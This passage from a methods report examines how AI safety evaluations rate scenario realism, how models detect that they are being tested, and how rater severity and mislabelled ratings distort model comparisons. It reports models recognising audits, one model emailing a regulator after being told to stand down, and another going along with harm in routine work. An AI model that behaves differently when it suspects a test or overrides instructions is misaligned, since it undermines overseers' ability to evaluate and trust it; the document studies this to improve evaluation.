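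Models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people considered more harmful, which suggests the average ratings contain useful information. But the scenarios inherited their labels from their domain and type of harm, and people never individually rated most of the 2,440 scenarios in the benchmark.

### How test suites rate realism

Simhi and colleagues also had people rate realism. Petrova and Burden (2026) did the same in *Pressure Reveals Character*, a suite of 904 scenarios that tests models for behaviour such as dishonesty, manipulation and resistance to oversight. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests models that use tools in risky situations, also used human ratings of realism.

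| Suite | Raters | Result on a scale of 1 to 5 | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | 25 people, at most 40 realism ratings in all | 4.0 for human harm, 3.4 for the control set | Standard deviation only |
| Petrova and Burden | Five people for each of 100 scenarios | 3.86 for plausibility, 3.91 for naturalness | None for these ratings |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Two people for each of 160 scenarios | 95.9% of judgements at least 3 on realism and two other properties | 91.9% on the combined verdict |

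None of the three papers reports a chance-corrected agreement coefficient for realism. Petrova and Burden give an alpha of 0.73, but for ratings of the models' answers. Their headline realism figure, 4.10, is higher than the two most relevant ratings because it also averages in ratings of clarity, relevance and how well a scenario tests the intended behaviour.

The numbers for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* are enough to calculate alpha for the combined verdict. Of the 320 individual judgements, 13 were failures. The two annotators disagreed on 13 scenarios, and each disagreement involves exactly one failure, so they never both failed the same scenario. Using the formula for two raters and two categories,

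α = 1 − (319 × 13) / (307 × 13) = −0.04

Agreement on 91.9% of scenarios is thus no better than chance, so it provides no evidence that the annotators could recognise a bad scenario. This does not prove that they were poor raters, because the scenarios had already been filtered, which tends to lower alpha.

A rougher estimate is possible for Petrova and Burden's plausibility ratings. In the ManagerBench study, ratings of the same scenario's realism had a standard deviation of about 0.86. If Petrova and Burden's raters varied as much, the averages of five ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.38 (0.86 / √5) even if all scenarios were equally plausible. Petrova and Burden report 0.46, which appears to be the standard deviation of the scenario averages. Real differences between scenarios would then account for only about 30% of the variance in those averages (1 − 0.38² / 0.46²). The overall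 average would still be sound, but the scenario averages would be a poor guide to which scenarios are the least realistic.

Other suites leave the scoring to models. In an audit with the tool Petri, one language model invents a situation and plays the user and the computer environment, while the model under test responds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) show the tested model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the audit 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

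Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated this score against human judgement. They labelled 65 transcripts by hand, but only for whether the model had openly suspected a test. Human labels are also scarce in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), where a single author labelled 50 samples of a model's reasoning, so agreement between human raters could not be measured.

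### Can people recognise a test?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and models could tell whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best of nine models reached an AUROC of 0.83. A simple human baseline did better, scoring 0.92.

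Models have probably improved since. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found values from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 newer models, and within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. But they used a different collection of transcripts, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.92 does not show that people are still ahead.

The human baseline makes the high realism ratings harder to interpret, because it shows that people recognise tests well, yet raters gave test scenarios 4 out of 5 for realism. The raters were probably judging the situation rather than the prompt. The instructions for ManagerBench asked whether a situation could plausibly occur, gave meal delivery by drone as an example of a realistic one, and told raters to ignore the two options. A farm manager may well face a storm and a choice about safety distances, but would not present the problem to a model as a choice between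 two options and ask for a reply that begins "My answer is".

Models' answers also depend on which question they are asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of transcripts based on SWE-bench. When they asked about the motivation behind an interaction, the model almost never chose the answer that indicated a test. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it labelled around nine in ten or more of them as tests. Both answers are defensible, because a real bug report can be part of a benchmark.

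### Does a realistic scenario seem real to the model?

Researchers usually cite human realism ratings to show that a model behaved as it would in real use. Testing this inference directly would require people's ratings and a model's verdicts for the same scenarios. ManagerBench comes closest to such a test. People gave its human-harm scenarios an average realism rating of 4.0, yet Simhi and colleagues found that some models' responses showed awareness of being tested. They do not report whether this happened less often in scenarios that people rated as more realistic.

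Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, provide stronger evidence, though without human ratings. Either the task itself or the simulated environment around it can reveal a test. To separate the two, they took real sessions in which UK AI Security Institute staff had used the coding assistant Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them in their simulation. Models could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

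They then used the same simulation for scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research. Every model they tested this way identified these scenarios as evaluations more often than it did real sessions. The environment was as convincing as before, so the models recognised the tests mainly by the unusual task. A person could reasonably find every detail of such a scenario believable, even though the model can infer that people rarely ask for such things outside a test.

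Models may also react to features that human raters would consider irrelevant. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts from different models. All six found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the verdicts. Models' realism scores are therefore an imperfect measure too, since they partly reflect writing style.

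*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. The audits continue real sessions, and a judge compares both the original session and the continuation with other real transcripts. Some real sessions look odd, so a low score for the continuation matters only if the original scored higher. Some of the comparison transcripts also contain misbehaviour, so that the judge cannot recognise an audit by misbehaviour alone.

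Human ratings are still useful for catching crude flaws. A careful reader can spot the ones Souly and colleagues mention, such as suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake program output and simulated users who do not act like real ones. If people find a scenario absurd, a capable model will probably detect the problem too. A low rating is therefore a good reason to rewrite a scenario, but a high one shows only that it has passed human review, which is the easier check. Ratings would be more informative if raters answered the question in Needham and colleagues' study about a mix of real transcripts and tests.

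### When realism, stakes and length change together

Suppose researchers run one model on two sets of scenarios and get these results:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean realism rating | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| What is at stake | A late delivery | A patient's life |
| Average length | 150 words | 600 words |
| Misbehaviour | 10% | 18% |

They might conclude that the model behaves worse when a scenario seems artificial, perhaps because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. But the sets also differ in stakes and length. If the three effects simply add up, then

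effect of realism + effect of stakes + effect of length = 8 percentage points

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different explanations satisfy it:

| Explanation | Lower realism | Higher stakes | Greater length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only realism matters | +8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Only stakes matter | 0 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Length matters, and the model behaves better when it suspects a test | −4 | 0 | +12 | +8 |

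In the last row, lower realism reduces misbehaviour, the opposite of what the researchers concluded. Running thousands more scenarios like these would make the 8-point figure more precise, but neither that nor better realism ratings would show how to divide it among the scenarios' properties. Statistical adjustment needs scenarios that combine those properties differently, such as short ones with high stakes, and these two sets have none.

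ManagerBench's two sets of scenarios have realism ratings of 4.0 and 3.4. GPT-4o chose the option that met its target in 56% of the human-harm scenarios and 97% of the control scenarios. Realism is unlikely to explain this difference, because the designers deliberately replaced people with furniture in the control scenarios. The realism gap is also uncertain. If the roughly 40 ratings were evenly divided and had a standard deviation of about 1, its margin of error would be about 0.6 points, as large as the gap itself.

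The obvious remedy, writing a more and a less realistic version of each scenario, is difficult because everything else has to stay the same. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by having the tested model criticise the auditor's planned action before each step and help choose the most lifelike version. The share of comparisons that the audits won rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. However, the audits also became longer, more gradual and less blunt, and they kept less closely to the situation they were supposed to test.

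Scores for concerning behaviour then rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it found proof of wrongdoing, was bluntly told to stand down and could not reach anyone responsible. That situation never arose in the more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits but went along with similar harm once it was part of routine work. In both cases the request had changed along with the realism, so the scores do not show how either model would have responded to a more convincing version of the original scenario.

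## Strict raters and uneven scale steps in ratings of hateful text

When only a few people rate each scenario, its average harm or realism rating depends partly on how strict those raters are. A large set of ratings of hateful social media comments shows how researchers can estimate raters' strictness and correct for it. Although the comments are not test items, people rated them on ordinal scales in much the same way, and researchers have since compared language models with those raters.

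### The comments and the questions

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

The raters answered up to ten questions about each comment. Nine had five answer levels. Some of these asked about the comment's sentiment, its respect for the group it was about, whether it attacked or defended that group, and whether it presented the group as inferior. Others asked how far the rater agreed that the comment was insulting, humiliating or dehumanising, or that it called for violence or genocide. The tenth asked whether the comment was hate speech, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear".

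According to the longer first version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), each rater received 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, which went to four raters each. The other six came from a small reference set that the researchers had picked by hand as clear examples of different levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Because every rater saw some of these, each reference comment received 500 to 1,200 ratings.

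### The many-facet Rasch model

Kennedy and colleagues wanted to separate how hateful a comment is from the habits of the people who rated it. They used the many-facet Rasch model, a form of item response theory that John Linacre developed in the 1980s for tests with human judges. It describes how likely a rater is to choose one level over the level just below:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

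P_k is the probability that the rater chooses level k. The four terms on the right share one scale, whose unit is the logit:

- θ is the comment's position, or how hateful it is.
- δ is the question's difficulty, or how hateful a comment must be to get high ratings on that question.
- α is the rater's severity, or how much more hateful a comment must be before this rater gives it a high rating.
- τ_k is the threshold for the step from level k−1 to level k, which makes some steps on a question harder than others.

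The term "severity" comes from exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. When the ratings measure hatefulness, a severe or "strict" rater also gives low ratings, and so is less likely than other raters to call a comment hateful.

The estimated difficulties ranged from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. This order is expected, since many comments are negative but few call for mass killing.

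Greater severity lowers the log-odds of each step up the scale. Suppose a comment is at position 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 1 − 0 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 for the first step, and 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for the next three. A strict rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. To convert these to probabilities, the lowest level gets a weight of 1, and each higher level gets the weight of the level below multiplied by e to the power of the log-odds for that step. Each level's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

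| Rater | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (severity −1) | 0% | 1% | 8% | 35% | 57% | 3.5 |
| Strict (severity 1) | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 2.0 |

Asked whether the comment is insulting, the lenient rater will most likely strongly agree, and the strict rater will most likely choose the neutral level. Each has applied their own standard correctly.

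Differences in raters' severity can reduce a measure of agreement almost to zero. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored 148 submissions from teams working on a creative task. The most generous rater's scores averaged 2.3 points more than the strictest rater's. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, even though the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. The differences in severity did not distort comparisons between teams, because all four people rated every submission. Such differences would distort comparisons between tasks in a campaign like OpenAI's for SWE-bench, in which different developers rated different tasks.

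Kennedy and colleagues argue that correcting for severity "supersedes" agreement between raters as a measure of quality. They think raters who differ in severity should give different ratings, as long as each rater is consistent. This is convincing for steady differences, but a careless rater is inconsistent whether strict or lenient, and the correction doesn't fix that.

They therefore also checked each rater's consistency with a statistic called infit, which is about 1 when a rater's answers vary as much as the model predicts and higher when they are more erratic. They dropped raters with values above 1.9 or below 0.37. Using this and other checks, such as how often raters noticed that a comment was about a particular group, they excluded almost a third of the raters. The reliability of the comments' positions was 0.94, but this applies only to the ratings that remained.

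### Thresholds out of order

The thresholds show whether raters use the levels of a scale as its designers intended. A rater's most likely answer depends on the comment's position minus the question's difficulty and the rater's severity. A middle level is more likely than the one below it when this value is above the threshold between them, and more likely than the one above it when the value is below the next threshold. If the next threshold is lower than the first, no value meets both conditions, so the level is never the most likely answer for any comment. Statisticians call such thresholds disordered.

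For a scale with three levels and a comment exactly in the middle, the probabilities might be:

| Thresholds | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 (in order) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1, then −1 (disordered) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the disordered case, raters choose the middle level even less often for any other comment.

Disorder means that the middle level adds little information, perhaps because raters rarely see a use for it or because they choose it when they are unsure. It does not mean that raters confuse high levels with low ones, since a more hateful comment would still get a higher average rating in both rows.

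The usual remedy is to merge adjacent levels, for example by counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that the research team did this for the human ratings. Only sentiment and respect kept all five levels, while other items, including violence and genocide, became yes-or-no questions.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested whether language models use the levels any better. They had nine models answer the same ten questions for 70 reference comments and for a larger set of 5,990. The table covers the nine questions with five levels, and the alphas come from the reference comments.

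| Question | Levels left after merging (people) | Order of thresholds (models) | Alpha, people | Alpha, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | In order | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Respect | 5 | In order | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Attack or defence | 4 | In order | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Insult | 4 | One step disordered | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Humiliation | 3 | In order | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Inferior status | 2 | One step disordered | 0.54 | 0.73 |
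| Dehumanisation | 2 | No overall order | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Violence | 2 | No overall order | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Genocide | 2 | No overall order | 0.64 | 0.55 |

People and models had trouble with mostly the same questions. Five levels make sense for sentiment, which comes in degrees, but it is much less clear what a rater would mean by neither agreeing nor disagreeing that a comment calls for genocide.

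Among the human raters, alpha rose on every question after merging, with large increases for status, dehumanisation and violence. Part of this increase comes from the merging itself, since two raters who chose "agree" and "strongly agree" no longer count as disagreeing. Merging also discards any real difference between the levels. With this many ratings, researchers can see which levels to merge. In a small campaign, a disordered threshold may arise by chance, so it would be safer to choose which levels to merge using half of the items and check the choice on the other half.

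OpenAI's keep-or-discard rule for SWE-bench also merges four levels into two, but OpenAI chose the boundary based on what the levels mean rather than on how developers had used the scale.

### High agreement on a scale that does not work

The models' ratings of violence show most clearly that alpha alone can't establish whether the five-level scale is working. Their alpha was 0.758, which is higher than the value for people and high enough for tentative conclusions by the customary standard. Yet the thresholds had no overall order.

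For example, suppose two raters judge ten comments on a scale from 0 to 4. Both give a 0 to six harmless comments and a 4 to three that openly call for violence. The last comment is borderline, and one rater gives it a 1 and the other a 3. The interval version of alpha is 0.94, even though the raters are two levels apart on the only comment that needed the middle of the scale.

Something similar may explain the models' results, if most comments either clearly call for violence or clearly do not. The choice of comments probably contributed too. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the thresholds from the larger set but calculated alpha for the 70 reference comments, which the researchers had selected as clear examples. For human raters, alpha on these nine questions was between 0.54 and 0.81 for the reference comments, but Sachdeva and colleagues found values below 0.5 for the whole collection before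 merging.

A simpler check is to count how often raters use each level. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted the same kind of model to ratings of summaries and verified that both people and language models had used all five levels. This check would find a level that nobody chooses, but it would miss one that raters occasionally choose but that is never the most likely answer.

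The same caution applies to the ADeLe scales, because their human check had too few ratings to show whether each level covers a distinct range of the scale.

### How strict are language models?

To compare models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. The last column compares a model's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent levels with those of a rater with zero severity, assuming the same thresholds.

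| Model | Severity | Odds of the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | About −1.16 | 3.2 times |

All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, so they rated comments as hateful more readily than at least half of the people did. Sachdeva and Boudol show the spread of human severities as a curve but give no standard deviation, so it is hard to tell how unusual Llama's severity would be in a person.

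The differences between models are modest compared with those between comments. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 2.31 for the comments' positions in part of the collection, while the most and least severe models are about one logit apart. Still, a difference of one logit can change how a comment near a cut-off is classified. According to UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, scores between −1 and 0.5 are neutral or ambiguous, and scores above 0.5 roughly correspond to hate speech. An uncorrected one-logit error would move a comment across two-thirds of the neutral range.

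Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated severities for a larger group of 33 models and compared them with Artificial Analysis's general capability index. The correlation was 0.52, so more capable models tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7. Many of the models also come from the same companies, and more capable models tend to be newer. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that better judgement, the spread of reasoning models or changes in training over time could explain the pattern, but the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

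A single severity also hides differences between questions. Given their overall severities, the models labelled comments as hate speech more often than expected, but generally labelled them less often as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models rated one comment about violence against disabled people as violent, but 75% of people also rated it as genocidal, compared with 11% of models. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret the extreme questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly.

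When Sachdeva and Boudol reordered the questions to put genocide first and sentiment last, the four least capable models became clearly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a higher level fell by almost half, although the comments and questions were the same. A benchmark builder who uses a model to rate items would have to keep the question order fixed, or the model's severity could change partway through the ratings.

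### What the model needs

The estimates work only if common items link the raters. Suppose one group rates only the first 50 comments and another rates only the next 50. If the first group's ratings are lower, its members may be stricter or its comments may be milder. Adding one logit to the positions of the first 50 comments and one to the severities of their raters would leave every prediction unchanged, so the data fit both explanations equally well.

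The model can compare two raters who share no items if other raters link them in a chain. If Ana and Bo have rated one comment in common and Bo and Cem another, the model can compare Ana with Cem. Kennedy and colleagues created these links by giving everyone some reference comments and by mixing small groups of ordinary comments between raters, and they confirmed that the result was a single network. OpenAI's developers rated about 55 SWE-bench tasks each. If OpenAI assigned the tasks at random, the developers are almost certainly linked as well, and researchers could use the released ratings to estimate how much of their disagreement came from differences in severity.

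The ratings also have to be independent, because once raters agree on a score in a consensus meeting, their final scores no longer show who was strict.

Reliable estimates of rater severity also require enough answers from each rater. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for their severity estimates, but each rater had given up to 260 answers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 20 answers per rater would give a reliability of only about 0.55. The 0.94 is itself probably too high, because a rater's ten answers about one comment are not independent. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate model would give a more accurate estimate.

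The model also assumes that all the questions measure one underlying property. This assumption is plausible for hateful comments but doesn't hold perfectly. Answers about violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, while the weakest correlation between two questions was 0.31. Combining ratings of clarity and difficulty in this way would make little sense for coding tasks, since a task can be both clear and very hard.

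The standard version gives each rater a single severity for all items. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that a rater's severity can vary somewhat with whom a comment is about. Black raters' odds of choosing a higher level were typically 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for equally hateful comments about white people. For white raters, the ratio was 0.97. In a benchmark, a developer might similarly be strict about tasks from a familiar project and lenient about others. A rating can also depend on the items a person has just seen (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026).

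Researchers can add terms for such effects, but each term requires more data. With three ratings per item and a few dozen items per rater, a benchmark builder can probably estimate each rater's overall severity and little else.

### Errors that all raters share

The model measures raters' severity only relative to one another. If every rater became one logit more severe and every comment one logit more hateful, all the predicted ratings would stay the same, so researchers have to fix a zero point by convention. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which uses the many-facet Rasch model in selecting items for a test of how well people understand charts, mentions that such constraints are needed.

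Comparing raters only with one another can't reveal an error they all share. For example, all nine language models called comments hateful more readily than the median person. Sachdeva and Boudol could see this only because they had placed the models on a scale based on human ratings. The models' ratings alone would have shown that some models were stricter than others, but not that the whole group differed from people.

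Comparing the models' ranking of the comments with the human ranking would hardly have revealed the difference either. Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings, and its ranking of the comments correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. The shared error would therefore matter when applying a fixed cut-off but would hardly affect a ranking.

### Training and anchor items

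Training is meant to remove differences in severity before rating starts by giving raters the same understanding of the levels. The evidence that it works is weak. Kennedy and colleagues note that reviewers of hate speech often disagree even after intensive training with detailed criteria. The medical lecturers who rated exam questions also differed widely in severity despite their training.

The studies did not measure severity before and after training, so training may still have reduced the differences between raters. Training can also make each rater more consistent, and the statistical correction depends on that consistency but cannot produce it. Clearer rating levels may also make raters more consistent. Kennedy and colleagues expect more objective answer options than "agree" and "strongly agree" to reduce the differences in severity.

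Anchor items, like the reference comments, have an established score and are rated by many raters. They link raters who share no other items, and a short trial on them shows how strict a new rater is. Repeating some of them later can show whether a rater's strictness has changed. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), strictness can drift over time and needs monitoring, which an initial training session cannot provide.

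For SWE-bench, OpenAI's engineers had already carefully labelled the 50 tasks in the entry test. Mixing a few such tasks into each developer's later work would have shown who was consistently stricter than the engineers. OpenAI could then have treated a lone rating of 2 differently depending on how often that developer gave 2s.

Anchors with expert labels can also expose an error that all the ordinary raters share, if the experts do not share it. Choosing the anchors takes some care. In the hate speech study, average scores rose with each level of the reference set, as intended, but hostile and dehumanising comments scored much the same, as did violent and genocidal ones. Some comments seemed to belong one level higher or lower than the researchers had placed them. Six anchors also made up almost a quarter of the 26 comments each rater scored, though a benchmark builder with longer rating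 sessions could use a smaller share.

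## What a difference in rated properties says about a difference between models

Correcting for strict raters gives a better description of the items, but researchers usually collect ratings because they want to compare models. With difficulty ratings, they can make three kinds of claim about two models, A and B:

- **Overall lead:** A passes more items than B.
- **Gap:** A does worse on items rated hard than on items rated easy.
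- **Difference between gaps:** A's results fall more than B's from the easy items to the hard ones.

Two models can have the same overall score but fail different questions. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The exam authority publishes the share of students who answered each question wrongly. Some models with almost the same score had nearly opposite error patterns. One failed mainly the questions that students also found hard, while another solved the hardest questions but failed some that students found easy.

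### What wrong labels do

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard items, and raters mislabel 20% of each group. The items labelled easy then include 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. If model A passes 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, it passes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% of the items labelled easy.

| | Easy | Hard | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct labels | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 70% |
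| B, correct labels | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 70% |
| A, 20% of labels wrong | 82% | 58% | 24 points | 70% |
| B, 20% of labels wrong | 76% | 64% | 12 points | 70% |

The overall result stays the same because it is calculated without the labels, but this holds only if the set of items is fixed. If a benchmark builder used the same labels to discard the hard items, A would lead by 82% to 76% instead of tying.

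Both gaps shrink to 60% of their true size, and the difference between them falls from 20 points to 12. When the two groups are equal in size and the error rate is e in each direction, each gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Two raters who independently make such errors on 20% of the items agree on 68% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so under these assumptions the square root of a benchmark's kappa is the fraction of the true gap that remains.

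Unequal groups make the problem worse. With 180 easy and 20 hard items and the same error rates, the group labelled hard contains 16 hard items and 36 easy ones, and A's gap falls from 40 points to 11. Random errors can also hide a reversal in which model does better. In the original, evenly divided benchmark, if A led B by 20 points on easy items and trailed by 5 on hard ones, the two would appear equal on the items labelled hard.

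Rating errors that depend on another property can make two models' gaps look different when they are the same. Suppose half of the easy items and half of the hard ones are long. Model A passes 80% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, whatever their length. Model B does 10 points better than A on short items and 10 points worse on long ones, so both models drop by 20 points from easy to hard. The raters tend to mistake length for difficulty. They label 20 of the 50 long easy items as hard and 20 of the 50 short hard items as easy, so 20% of the labels are again wrong in each direction.

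| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| B | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

B now seems to cope worse with difficulty, although only length affects it more than A.

### How uncertain the difference is

The number of items limits the conclusions too. The variance of a pass rate p on n items is p(1 − p) / n. The difference between gaps combines four pass rates, and if the models' results are independent, the four variances add up. With the wrong labels,

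standard error = √[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 100] = 0.09

The estimated difference is therefore 12 points, with a standard error of about 9 and a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 30. With correct labels, the estimate would be 20 points and the interval 3 to 37. The random errors make a detectable difference inconclusive, and offsetting them would take about three times as many items.

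Both models attempt the same items, so their results are not independent. Subtracting B's result from A's on each item before averaging cancels out whatever makes an item easy or hard for both models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between different models' results on the same multiple-choice questions. With a correlation of 0.45, the standard error in the example would fall from 9 points to 6.7. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because some of that correlation comes from differences between easy and hard questions, which the split already accounts for.

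Pairing does not make the gap between one model's results on easy and hard items more precise, because the easy and hard items are different items. It also does not correct for wrong labels.

### Attenuation

The same weakening affects correlations between ratings and results. Let an item's rating be X = T + E, where T is its true level and E is random error, and let Y be a model's result on the item. If E has nothing to do with T or Y, the covariance of X and Y equals that of T and Y. The error only makes the ratings more spread out:

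corr(X, Y) = cov(T, Y) / [SD(X) × SD(Y)] = corr(T, Y) × SD(T) / SD(X)

Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, so SD(T) / SD(X) is its square root:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the true correlation between difficulty and success is −0.6 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.44, as the averaged ratings of emotional scenarios did, the observed correlation will be about −0.4. If the models' results on single items also had a reliability of only 0.5, for example because each model made only one attempt, the correlation would weaken further, to about −0.28.

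Park and colleagues' data show how much a better measure can matter. They compared two measures of each question, the official points (three or four, set by the exam's designers) and the students' error rate. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations between each measure and the models' average success.

| Measure of difficulty | Models answering directly | Models with more computing time to reason |
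|---|---|---|
| Official points | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Students' error rate | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Some of the loss comes from the points having only two values, not from the designers misjudging the questions. The effect is similar when raters use only a small part of a longer scale. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the difficulty of items they had to classify. One model put all 250 items in the two lowest levels, and another put 181 of 244 in the lowest level. The ratings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.31 with how often the models were wrong, but ratings that varied so little could hardly predict much.

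To correct for attenuation, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. In the example, −0.4 / √0.44 gives back −0.6. The calculation is easy to do and easy to misuse:

- The reliability has to describe the ratings actually used. If three raters' average goes into the correlation, the reliability of one rater is too low and leads to overcorrection. A coefficient like r_WG, which leaves out the differences between items, is no substitute.
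- Estimates of reliability are often imprecise. If the true reliability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the corrected correlation could be anything from −0.73 to −0.52, even before allowing for the limited number of items.
- The correction makes an effect larger but no more certain. In the example of the mislabelled items, dividing by 0.6 restores the 20-point difference between gaps, but it also raises the standard error from 9 points to 15.
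- The formula assumes random errors. If raters mistake length for difficulty, it will magnify the effect of length along with that of difficulty.

The formula can give impossible values. An observed correlation of −0.6 and a reliability of 0.3 give −1.1, which means at least one of the numbers or assumptions is wrong. It is safer to report the uncorrected correlation as well.

### Which model falls faster?

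Even with perfect labels, which model has the larger gap can depend on how researchers measure the drop in accuracy. Suppose model A drops from 95% on easy items to 85% on hard ones, and model B drops from 60% to 45%. B loses more percentage points, 15 to A's 10, but A's error rate triples while B's rises by less than half.

| Measure of the fall | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 15 |
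| Log-odds | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| Growth in the failure rate | 3 times | 1.4 times |

B loses more percentage points, but A loses about twice as much in log-odds, and A's failure rate triples. Logistic curves like METR's use log-odds, so a researcher who fits one could conclude that difficulty affects A more, while one who compares pass rates could conclude that it affects B more.

Both measures are valid, but they answer different questions. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many more tasks will fail when the work gets harder. Log-odds suit a question about underlying ability, because a model that already passes 95% of easy items can gain at most five points on them, however able it is. But this use of log-odds assumes that a logistic curve relates ability to pass rate, and data from two groups of items cannot test that assumption.

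Some differences don't depend on the measure. In the example of the mislabelled items, A is better than B on easy items and worse on hard ones. Any measure that rises with the pass rate will show this reversal. If one model is ahead on both easy and hard items, researchers should name the measure they used and check whether another measure changes the conclusion.

### Treating levels as numbers

Ratings have a similar problem, because averaging their levels or fitting a straight line through them assumes that every step is the same size. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals and found that all those that analysed ordinal data made this assumption. It shows that the assumption can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversals, in which the group with the higher true average gets the lower average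 rating. The same errors can affect differences between gaps and trends.

To see how a reversal can happen, suppose the true unclarity of the tasks in each of two benchmarks is normally distributed, and raters give a task a 1, 2 or 3 when its unclarity exceeds 1, 2 or 3 respectively.

| | True mean | True SD | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
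| Benchmark P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Benchmark Q | 0.2 | 1.5 | 70% | 18% | 8% | 3% | 0.44 |

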